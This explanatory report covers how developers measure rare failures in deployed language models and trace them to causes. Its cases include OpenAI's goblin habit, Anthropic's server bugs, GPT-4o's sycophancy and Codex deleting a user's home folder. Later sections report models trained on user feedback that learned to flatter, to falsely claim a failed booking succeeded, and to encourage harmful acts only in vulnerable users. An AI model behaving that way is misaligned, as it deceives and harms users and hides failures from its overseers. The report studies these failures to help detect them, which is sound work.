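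### Searching where failures are likely

Random sampling soon becomes impractical for rarer patterns because it requires grading too many turns. Suppose a service has 10 million turns, 100 of which contain a dangerous failure, and the developer can grade only 100,000 turns. A random sample of that size would contain one failure on average, and 37% of such samples would contain none.

With *stratified sampling*, the developer divides the traffic into groups and samples some more heavily than others. Suppose a cheap classifier marks 100,000 turns as risky, and these include 80 of the 100 failures. The developer grades 50,000 turns from each group:

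| Group | Turns | Real cases | Turns graded | Cases found on average | Weight per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as risky | 100,000 | 80 | 50,000 | 40 | 2 |
| All other turns | 9,900,000 | 20 | 50,000 | 0.1 | 198 |

The developer now has about 40 cases to study instead of one. But dividing 40 cases by the 100,000 graded turns gives a rate forty times the true one, which is 1 per 100,000. To remove this bias, the developer has to weight each case by the inverse of its probability of being graded. Half of the risky turns were graded, so each case found there counts as two, while each case from the other group, where 1 in 198 turns was graded, counts as 198. The sample contains on average about 40 risky cases and 0.1 cases from the other group, so the weighted total averages 40 × 2 + 0.1 × 198, or about 100 cases in 10 million turns.

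Without the weights, the developer could also fix the wrong failure first. If a second pattern occurred 1,000 times, always in turns the classifier rated harmless, the sample would contain about five cases of it. The second pattern would then look one-eighth as common as the first, though it would actually be ten times as common.

Reweighting makes the estimate correct on average, but individual estimates can still be far off. In about nine samples out of ten, the developer finds no failures among the turns the classifier marked harmless and estimates a total of around 80. In most of the rest, the developer finds one such failure and estimates around 280. The typical error is about 63 cases, which is smaller than the 100 for a random sample but still large. If the classifier had marked 98 of the 100 failures as risky, the typical error would be about 22.

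If the developer in this example graded only the risky turns, they could grade all 100,000 and find 80 failures, but would have no way to learn of the other 20. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), which uses AI labels to study online comments, guards against this. In its method, the first batch of reliable labels covers comments at all levels of the AI's score, and a simple statistical model trained on those labels chooses later batches. A fixed share of each batch is always picked at random. If that share is a quarter, the variance of the result can be at most about four times that of random sampling, however badly the AI labels the comments.

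OpenAI has a search method called LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively). OpenAI's *Research and Releases* describes it as a combination of logistic classifiers and reasoning models that identifies valuable data for safety evaluations. A logistic classifier can turn an embedding into a probability, and it takes little enough compute to run on millions of conversations. As the name suggests, such a search can be recursive. A reasoning model can grade the conversations that the classifier scores highest, and those grades can be used to train a better classifier, which then selects the next conversations to grade.

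This is a good way to find examples, but each round moves the sample further from ordinary traffic. To estimate prevalence too, a developer has to record every conversation's chance of selection, and conversations with no chance of selection cannot contribute to the estimate. For future work, Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling with a correction for rare failures. They add that this approach would still miss dangers that arise only when a new model has abilities that earlier conversations did not call on.

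Drawing turns at random makes long conversations more likely to be sampled, as does one of Clio's sampling methods. This is fine for estimating the failure rate per turn. To estimate the share of conversations that contain a failure, the developer has to give turns from long conversations less weight and check the whole conversation, not just the sampled turn.

### Making a model fail more often

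A failure can be rare because few users ask the kind of question that causes it, or because the model usually answers that question well and only occasionally produces something harmful. Searching the traffic helps find unusual questions. For unusual answers, researchers can use *importance sampling*, drawing answers from a distribution where failures are common and then correcting the estimate for the difference between that distribution and the model's own.

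Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, created deliberately unsafe versions of the model they wanted to test. An unsafe version answers the same question, and each of its answers *x* gets the weight

*w*(*x*) = *P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*),

where *P*(*x*) is the probability that the original model would write that answer and *Q*(*x*) is the probability that the unsafe version would. The estimated chance of harm is the total weight of the harmful answers divided by the number of answers sampled.

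Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer one time in ten, and the original model is a thousand times less likely to write each such answer. Among 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 50 will be harmful, each with a weight of 0.001. Their total weight is about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimated rate of one in 10,000 for the original model. Without the weights, the developer would report that the original model gives harmful answers 10% of the time.

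On tests of misuse and misalignment, Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. At that rate, a developer who drew 500 answers from the original model would have only a 5% chance of seeing even one harmful answer.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) estimates, without a separate unsafe model, how often TinyStories-8M, a small model that writes children's stories, produces text that is very hard to read. The researchers cut a story off at some point, had the model write a new ending, and accepted or rejected the result by a rule that favoured unusual text. They repeated this many times with different strengths of bias, then combined and reweighted the samples. They chose a small model partly because the method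 takes so much computing, and applying it to a commercial model would be a much bigger job.

Importance sampling can fail without any obvious sign. If the original model sometimes produces a harmful answer that the unsafe version rarely writes, the sample will probably miss that answer and the estimate will be too low. The unsafe version therefore has to readily produce every kind of harmful answer that the original can, and nobody can be sure that it does for failures they have not yet seen.

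Both methods estimate the risk for a given prompt. To get a rate for a whole service, the developer has to average over the prompts users send, or extrapolate from a smaller set, as Jones and colleagues did. Dorman and colleagues suggest combining their single-prompt estimates with such extrapolation.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

A pattern's overall rate can fall because users' topics change, even if the model has not improved. Suppose a pattern occurs in 60 of every 100,000 turns about homework and 10 of every 100,000 other turns, whichever model is in use. If homework makes up 40% of turns in early December, during term, and 10% over the holidays, the overall rate will fall from 30 to 15 per 100,000. A developer who released a new model between the two measurements could wrongly conclude that it had halved the failure rate.

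Using OpenAI's data, Williams and colleagues compared how much weekly failure rates varied under the same model with how much they changed from one model to the next. Across their categories of misbehaviour, the median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between adjacent deployments, but the largest differences were between deployments. A large jump after a release is therefore stronger evidence than a small one that the model has changed.

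The weekly variation may come from changes in traffic or from changes to the product. While each model was in use, OpenAI updated the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation) and made other adjustments, so a period under one model name can include several somewhat different products. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of these updates from those of changing traffic.

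Some of the variation may also be due to chance. The sample for GPT-5 contained about 200,000 conversations from almost 14 weeks, or about 14,000 a week. A failure with a prevalence of 20 per 100,000 would therefore appear about three times a week. Chance alone could easily produce two cases one week and four the next, which would double the measured rate. The researchers excluded weeks with less than half the usual number of conversations, which removes the noisiest weeks, but the remaining weekly samples are still small.

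The time of year could also affect comparisons between models. The sample for GPT-5.1 ended on December 9, while the one for GPT-5.2 ran from December 11 to January 31. Any difference between the two could partly reflect what people ask about over Christmas and New Year.

A grader may make errors at different rates on two models, even when their traffic is identical. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that reusing one set of error rates for several models assumes the grader behaves the same way on each. If a new model's more confident style raised the grader's false-positive rate from 0.10% to 0.13%, the uncorrected failure rate would rise by about 30 per 100,000 with no increase in real failures. Using the same grader before and after a release does not prevent this, so people should check a sample of flags from both models.

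The cleanest comparison is to run both models at the same time and assign users to them at random. Holidays, news events and changes in the mix of tasks then affect both groups alike, and the developer can keep the system prompt the same. If the old model is no longer in use, the developer can reweight its conversations to match the new mix of topics, though this corrects only for differences the developer has measured. The developer can also have both models continue the same past conversations.

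A fair comparison still needs enough data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 16 to 8 cases per 100,000 turns, a developer needs about 300,000 turns from each model, even with a perfect grader. A company with 10,000 turns a day, split evenly between the two models, would need two months to collect them.

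## Tracing a pattern to its cause

A failure rate shows how big a problem is but not what to change. The fault may lie in the model's training, the system prompt, a product feature built around the model or the servers that run it. The only change may also be in what users ask for. Developers try to tell these causes apart by comparing failure rates between groups of conversations.

| Possible cause | Comparison | Result that would support it |
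|---|---|---|
| Training | Old and new versions of the model on the same requests, in several products | The new version fails more often in all of them |
| System prompt | The same model with and without a particular instruction | The failure stops when the instruction is gone |
| Product feature | Conversations with the feature on and off, or the app and the API | The failure occurs only where the feature is on |
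| Serving infrastructure | The same model on different hardware platforms and dates | The rate differs between platforms, or jumps on the day of a server change |
| Change in users | The old model on recent conversations | The old model fails on them just as often |

Comparing languages can help too, though the result is often ambiguous. A failure that occurs only in Georgian may come from a lack of Georgian training text, or from people who write in Georgian asking about different things.

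One comparison alone can mislead. In this invented example, half of an assistant's traffic comes from the company's app and half from the API, and the figures are failures per 100,000 turns:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| App | 10 | 40 |
| API | 10 | 10 |

The new model does no worse than the old one in the API, but a developer who compared only versions would see the average rate rise from 10 to 25 and blame training. The developer could next send the new model API requests with the app's system prompt. If the rate rises to 40, the prompt is the cause, at least in combination with the new model. If it stays at 10, the developer can look at the app's other features, or at differences between app and API users.

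### OpenAI's goblins

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for particular verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

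The word "goblin" had become 2.75 times as common, but OpenAI did not find its prevalence especially alarming. That was understandable, since a rare word can become that much more common and still be rare, and an occasional unneeded "goblin" does little harm. A few months later, with GPT-5.4, OpenAI and its users noticed an even bigger increase.

This time OpenAI found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated in one feature. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the system prompt for the one called "Nerdy" told the model to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

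Suppose that 100,000 responses contained 1,000 mentions. Nerdy's 2,500 responses would contain 667 of them, or about 267 per 1,000 responses. The other 97,500 would contain 333, or about 3.4 per 1,000. The mention rate under Nerdy was therefore about 78 times the rate in the rest of the traffic. This ratio is the same whatever the total number of mentions.

OpenAI reasoned that an internet trend would have spread more evenly. The ratio alone does not show that training was the cause, because the Nerdy prompt could have produced some of the mentions of creatures on its own, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk more about fantasy games. OpenAI suspected training because the mentions had increased from one model release to the next.

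OpenAI used Codex to compare responses from the model's reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it gave higher scores to the responses with those words. Both sets of responses answered the same tasks, so a difference in topic cannot explain the difference in scores.

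OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but a figure of 76.2% requires at least 21 (16 out of 21). If creature words made no difference to the score, a result of 16 or more out of 21 would occur about 1.3% of the time. A developer who checks many reward signals may find one that looks suspicious by chance, but this one was attached to the setting where the goblins were concentrated. The reward may have favoured playful responses in general, which happened to contain more creatures, but the effect on training would be the same.

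The reward applied only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the mentions came from other traffic. OpenAI therefore tracked mentions during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that they grew by nearly the same proportion in both cases. It concludes that the style spread from responses with the prompt to responses without it. Something else in training that encouraged creature words everywhere could also have produced the same pattern. The surest test would be to train a second copy of the model without the Nerdy reward, but this would be expensive for a large model, and OpenAI does not report doing it.

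OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It investigated further and added raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons to its list of suspicious words, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Fine-tuning on the model's own outputs probably helped the habit spread, because a model trained on examples that mention goblins mentions them more in the next set of examples.

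OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward signal from training and filtered out training data that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it showed another increase over GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy setting. This is strong evidence that the model had acquired the habit and no longer needed Nerdy's instructions.

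OpenAI's employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, so the company added an instruction to suppress them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction, which tells the model to avoid goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless one is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The instruction leaves the trained tendency in place, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction for users who want the creatures back. An investigation in November, when the numbers looked harmless, might have reduced the goblin mentions in GPT-5.5.

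### Three faults in Claude's servers

OpenAI had a word to search for, but in August and early September 2025 Anthropic had only a confusing mix of complaints that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the complaints to three faults in the infrastructure that runs the models.

| Fault | Began | Models | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | Worse answers |
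| A misconfiguration corrupted the output | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code |
| A compiler bug disrupted the choice of the next token | August 25–26 | Haiku 3.5, probably some of Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The most probable token sometimes disappeared from the options |

Someone who used Sonnet 4 at the end of August could have run into all three.

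The misrouted requests went to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could take in a million tokens at once. At first this happened to about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29 Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests across servers, and the share rose until it reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. The routing was also "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Some users therefore got a run of bad answers while others had no trouble, and a user who repeated a question may have reached the same faulty server each time.

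About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. The fault was much rarer on other companies' platforms, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The other two faults did not affect these platforms. Comparing platforms would have given Anthropic a strong clue that the model itself was sound, but only with a quality measure sensitive enough to detect the fault.

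Anthropic's evaluations did not show the decline in Claude's quality that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Averaging would also have made the decline harder to see. If sending requests to the wrong servers cut the success rate on a task from 80% to 60%, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower the overall rate by only 0.16 percentage points, and misrouting 16% would lower it by 3.2 points. An evaluation run only on correctly configured servers would show no decline. Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users.

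Complaints jumped on August 29, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them to that day's routing change. It had no clear way to match online reports with recent infrastructure changes. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the company said that each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates. The date when complaints rise is weak evidence of their cause when a company makes many changes a week, and a fault present since August 5 could not have begun with a change on August 29.

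Anthropic's privacy rules limit engineers' access to conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not examine the answers they needed to reproduce a fault. Aggregate analysis would have been a poor substitute, because a two-sentence summary of a conversation is unlikely to include a stray Thai character.

The compiler bug was difficult to reproduce even with a suitable prompt. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular chip, in this case Google's TPUs. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after the faulty one and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's engineers had also accidentally hidden it in December 2024, when they added a workaround for a related problem. They exposed the deeper bug in August 2025 when they removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the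 underlying cause.

Anthropic's diagnosis changed during the investigation. *Model output quality* (2025), the company's public log of the incident, listed two resolved bugs on September 9. Three days later the company added Opus 3 to the affected models, and on September 17 it published the account, which described three bugs. It undid the compiler-related change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it had not reproduced the problem on that model. Anthropic said detailed user reports helped it identify and isolate the bugs.

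The programmer Mike Hearn, quoted by InfoQ, was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests (small automatic checks of individual pieces of code) and by Anthropic's plan to rely even more on evaluations. His criticism is fair for the corrupted output, and Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters. Unit tests might have been less likely to catch the compiler bug, since code that fails only in certain contexts can pass when an engineer tests it alone.

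### Removing one thing at a time

A developer who suspects that the system prompt is causing a failure can test this within hours by *ablation*, which means removing one part of the prompt and checking whether the failure stops. Testing a suspected reward signal the same way would require retraining the model.

xAI used ablation in July 2025, after its chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler" on X. An update had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions, which were live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI traced the behaviour to three instructions. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and another to reply like a human and be engaging. Matching the tone of a post sounds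 harmless, but when the post is hateful the instruction invites a hateful reply.

Anthropic used the same method on the word limit that hurt Claude Code in April 2026. The limit had passed several weeks of internal testing. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how Anthropic later removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed that the limit caused a 3% drop in performance. A drop that small is easy to miss. If it means a fall from 80% to 77% of tasks solved, a developer who tests separate sets of tasks with and without the limit needs about 2,900 tasks in each set for an 80% chance of detecting it.

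Removing lines one at a time can also give the wrong answer when they interact. If two instructions cause a failure only in combination, removing either one stops it, so each looks like the whole cause. If either is enough alone, removing one changes nothing, so neither appears to be a cause. Anthropic says the word limit caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because even ten lines have 1,024 possible combinations.

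The other changes behind the Claude Code complaints were in the product. Anthropic quickly confirmed that the API was unaffected, and because API customers use the same models, training and the servers were unlikely causes. One fault affected the reasoning that Claude keeps from earlier in a session. Anthropic had meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, but a bug cleared it on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The bug also made the system reprocess text that it would normally have stored. Anthropic believes this is why other users were reaching their usage limits too fast, a complaint that had looked unrelated.

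Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm this bug. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning had suppressed it in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. Comparing sessions that had been idle for an hour with ones that had not would have exposed it, but a developer would have to suspect idle time to make that comparison.

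Some failures need several conditions at once. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. OpenAI said this usually happened when users had given Codex full access to their computer, with no automatic review and no sandbox to confine it to a restricted area (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model tried to create a temporary folder by redefining HOME, the setting that gives the location of the user's personal folder, and then deleted the personal folder by mistake. OpenAI could train the model not to make this mistake, but a sandbox would also limit the damage from mistakes that nobody has discovered yet.

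An investigation can also end without finding a main cause. After complaints that Codex had been getting worse, OpenAI's Codex team reported in October 2025 that it had found no large problem that would explain a consistent decline (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*). The team blamed a combination of smaller faults and gradual shifts in behaviour, some of them encouraged by new features.

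OpenAI's investigation seems to have missed at least one fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the outside developer johnzfitch, traces a regression to a security change that first shipped on October 1, a month before OpenAI published its findings. By this account, johnzfitch reported the cause on January 8, 2026, with benchmarks and a way to reproduce the fault, and a fix followed the next day. OpenAI's conclusion that the general complaints had no single large cause could still be right, because the regression may have affected too few people to explain them. But a search that finds no single large cause can still miss a specific, fixable fault.

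### Failures in open-source models

Companies chose to publish these cases, so they do not show which causes are most common. In *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a larger set of failures in open-source models, which people can run on their own machines. They started with 5,302 reports that users of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models had posted on GitHub. A keyword search and two rounds of reading reduced these to 705 confirmed failures. Two researchers independently labelled the symptom and cause of each.

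Most of the failures had causes outside the model. Yu and colleagues attribute 45.7% of the failures to the environment, such as incompatible software libraries or too little memory, and 25.4% to the user's configuration or misuse of the software. Defects in the software that accompanies the model account for 14.3%, and problems with data and files for 11.8%. The cause of the remaining 2.8% is unknown.

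But 61.1% of the failures were crashes, which are unlike most of the patterns in this report. The mix of causes was different in the 239 cases where the model ran but behaved incorrectly, for example by producing gibberish or repeating itself. By the study's counts, the environment caused 29% of these, the user's configuration another 29%, and software defects 26%. Many of the defects were in the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The tokenizer is therefore one of the first things to check when a model produces nonsense but does not crash.

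Yu and colleagues argue that their findings are also relevant to closed models such as GPT-4, because these have similar architectures and rely on much of the same software. That is a good reason to expect the same kinds of fault in hosted services, but not in the same proportions. People who run Llama at home each have to find library versions that work together, whereas OpenAI's engineers assemble the software for all ChatGPT users. An incompatibility that would produce hundreds of reports from home users might therefore occur once in a hosted service, where engineers may catch it before release. If they don't, it can affect a large share of users at once.

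The researchers found reports by searching for words like "crash", "error" and "hang", and kept only those in which they could confirm a definite failure. A person whose assistant flatters them or invents a book title is unlikely to report it on GitHub in those terms. The study also excluded failures during pre-training, the initial training on a large body of text. Its list of causes has no category for the developer's training data or rewards, so the study could hardly have found that these were a common cause.

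*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) is a closer comparison for hosted services. It covers incidents between June 2020 and February 2024 at Microsoft, whose services include access to OpenAI's GPT models. Among serious incidents with a detailed diagnosis, infrastructure caused 27.2%, configuration 24.5%, code bugs 21.5%, customers' use of the service 14.1% and operators' errors 12.7%. The configuration errors here were mostly the provider's own. People, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of all the AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services, partly because users often noticed the bad output.

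Engineers at Microsoft often stopped an incident without repairing its cause. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the serious incidents, but engineers ended only 7.6% by changing code. They ended 15.2% by rolling back to an earlier version and 22.4% with improvised measures, and 19.7% stopped without intervention. Stopping the incident first makes sense when customers are waiting, but it means that the end of a failure is poor evidence that anyone has found its cause.

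Only 10.7% of the serious incidents involved worse responses from the model. Most were slow or unavailable services and failed deployments. Chen and colleagues' list of causes also has no category for the model's training, so a habit like the goblins would not fit naturally into it. Their figures are useful for deciding where to look when a service suddenly gets worse, but they do not measure how often a recurring misbehaviour comes from the servers rather than from training.

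## When user ratings become a training signal

Ratings help developers find failures, but some developers also use them as a reward signal, which trains the model to produce whatever users approve of. If users approve of a fault, training makes it more common, and ratings rise when they should have revealed the problem. A habit that developers trace to training may therefore have started with users' preferences.

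Meta has described one such system in detail. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart that people can attach to a message from the Meta AI chatbot. The loop has five steps:

1. Users react to responses. At Meta, about 0.1% of messages got a heart.
2. The developer trains a *reward model* to predict the reaction. Meta's learned from a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts.
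3. Reinforcement learning makes responses with high predicted scores more frequent.
4. The new model gives people different answers, which attract some users and drive others away.
5. The users who remain react to the new answers, and the developer trains on those reactions.

Han and colleagues carried out the first three steps on a Llama model and tested the results on live users, with at least a million prompts for each version. They combined the hearts with scores for helpfulness and safety, and varied only the weight of the hearts. A small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and a larger one by 28%. A million prompts yield about 1,000 hearts at the usual rate, so the smaller gain is about 97 extra hearts. The 95% confidence interval for that gain runs from under 1% to nearly 19%. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the interval treats every prompt as independent and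 one user can give dozens of hearts.

The version with the larger weight scored 16% lower for helpfulness, and it said goodbye too often. People tend to give a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The share of responses with the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes repeated its farewells turn after turn to someone who was still writing. The reward model also gave lower scores to justified refusals, because few people give a heart when an assistant refuses their request.

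The last two steps are harder to observe. Han and colleagues found that new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. This may only mean that enthusiasts stay, but they will then supply more of the later ratings. Experimental evidence also suggests that flattery makes people want to return. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied *sycophancy*, excessive agreement or flattery, and found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In an earlier version of the study (2025), with 1,604 participants, people rated sycophantic answers higher, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again, though willingness to return is weaker evidence than returning.

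In an invented example, half of a service's users like flattery and give flattering answers a thumbs-up 80% of the time, while the other half give them a thumbs-up 40% of the time, for an average of 60%. If 90% of the first group and 80% of the second stay after each release, then after five releases the first group makes up 64% of the remaining users, and the same answers get a thumbs-up 66% of the time. The developer sees approval rise, though the answers are no better and no user has changed how they rate them.

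### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI could check much of that account against its own records. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial individually. Tests before release generally went well, and OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares the results. The small number of people who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, even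 though its Model Spec discourages sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease, and later said this was the wrong call.

The A/B test was a poor check on this update because OpenAI's A/B tests measure, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model to earn good ratings. A model that had learned to flatter users would probably pass.

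OpenAI is less certain about the cause. It believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. As a hypothetical example of how this could happen, suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while two new signals each give the frank answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If only one new signal is added, with a fifth of the total weight, the frank answer still scores higher, 0.66 to 0.58. If both are added, with a fifth each, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.66 to 0.62. A developer who tested each new signal separately would therefore miss the problem.

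But OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it does not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have tested the explanation directly. OpenAI is also unsure about the role of memory, which made sycophancy worse in some cases but, as far as it could tell, not in general.

Users noticed the problem quickly. OpenAI started the rollout on a Thursday, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. That night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

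Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) investigated the episode for the New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises their findings: the new version won its A/B test because people came back to it more often, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. If the newspaper is right, a test for sycophancy might not have changed the decision to release it, because managers already had the warning.

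OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try models early and announce even subtle updates. It also promised to block a release over doubts about the model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good. This is probably the most useful promise, because a sycophancy test will not detect the next unexpected problem. A few days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help only if the company measured satisfaction by something other than how often people return, since the sycophantic version reportedly did well on that measure.

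The Decoder also reports that OpenAI later made GPT-5 warmer because users missed GPT-4o's friendliness. Many of these users had spent months with GPT-4o, so it is unclear from their requests whether the model led them to prefer warmth or attracted people who already did.

### What Claude's users approve of

Sharma, McCain and colleagues measured how often conversations with Claude put users' judgement at risk, and whether users minded. Their main sample was about 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out those with negligible risk, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest for three kinds of risk, on a scale from "none" to "severe". The frequencies come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

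| Risk | What a severe case looks like | Frequency of severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | The user routinely leaves questions of right and wrong to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many personal decisions | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, at one in 50 to one in 70. The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, there would be about 76,000 severe cases of distorted beliefs daily at the rate found.

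These figures measure potential harm, and the severe rates are sensitive to small grading errors. Opus came within one level of the human rating in over 95% of cases, but on a four-level scale this measure treats a "moderate" rating and a "severe" rating as agreeing. If Opus wrongly rated even one conversation in 2,000 as severe for distorted beliefs, about two-thirds of the cases in the first row would be mistakes. The researchers say their method gives a broad picture, not high-precision estimates.

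When the same analysis was applied to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. This was true for all three kinds of risk and across subjects, so the difference isn't just due to generous ratings from people who discuss their relationships.

When there were signs that users had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its judgements, approval fell well below average for distorted actions and value judgements. Part of this drop comes from the method, because the grader counted regret as one of these signs. For distorted beliefs, approval stayed above average even when users appeared to have acted on them, probably because most of these users still held the beliefs.

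Each rating covers a whole conversation, and the researchers could not tell how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. Cheng and colleagues' experiments help because they compared people's reactions to sycophantic and less sycophantic answers. Together the two studies are good evidence that ratings reward this behaviour, at least in the short term.

Whether training would reinforce answers that undermine the user's judgement depends on the reward model. Sharma, McCain and colleagues tested a *preference model*, a reward model trained on people's choices between answers. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations in which the next answer could undermine the user's judgement, and kept the 360 most likely to go wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and the preference model chose the best from samples of different sizes. Choosing from a larger sample imitates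 stronger training, because the best answer in it tends to score higher. If half the answers to a prompt were harmful, a scorer that avoided them whenever possible would pick one from a sample of eight only when all eight were harmful, which would happen about once in 256 samples.

Anthropic's standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, left the rate roughly unchanged. It did not have the strong preference for risky answers that the raw ratings might suggest, but using it for training would not remove the fault either. The grader sometimes gave different labels to answers that seemed equivalent, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. The prompts were also artificial and chosen to provoke problematic answers.

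### From simulated users to live ones

Months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had shown what such training could do. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained small models on ratings from simulated users played by other language models. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error the user could not see. Users tended to rate the assistant badly if it mentioned the error, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another, users who wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, approved of encouragement, and the assistant learned to encourage them.

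The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the second setting reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while continuing to give the other 98% appropriate advice. This still happened when the descriptions no longer called the users gullible.

Neither of two obvious remedies worked reliably. Mixing in safety data, even as three-quarters of the training set, did little to reduce the harm, though it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies in the booking setting, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. Scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change after the harmful training. When only 2%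 of users rewarded harm, the models' scores were no different from the original model's, probably because the benchmark questions contained nothing to suggest a vulnerable user.

The researchers chose what the simulated users would reward, so the experiments cannot show how many real people rate this way. But a small minority of such users was enough to cause the failure. Judging a model by its average behaviour is therefore risky, because 2% of users hardly affect the average.

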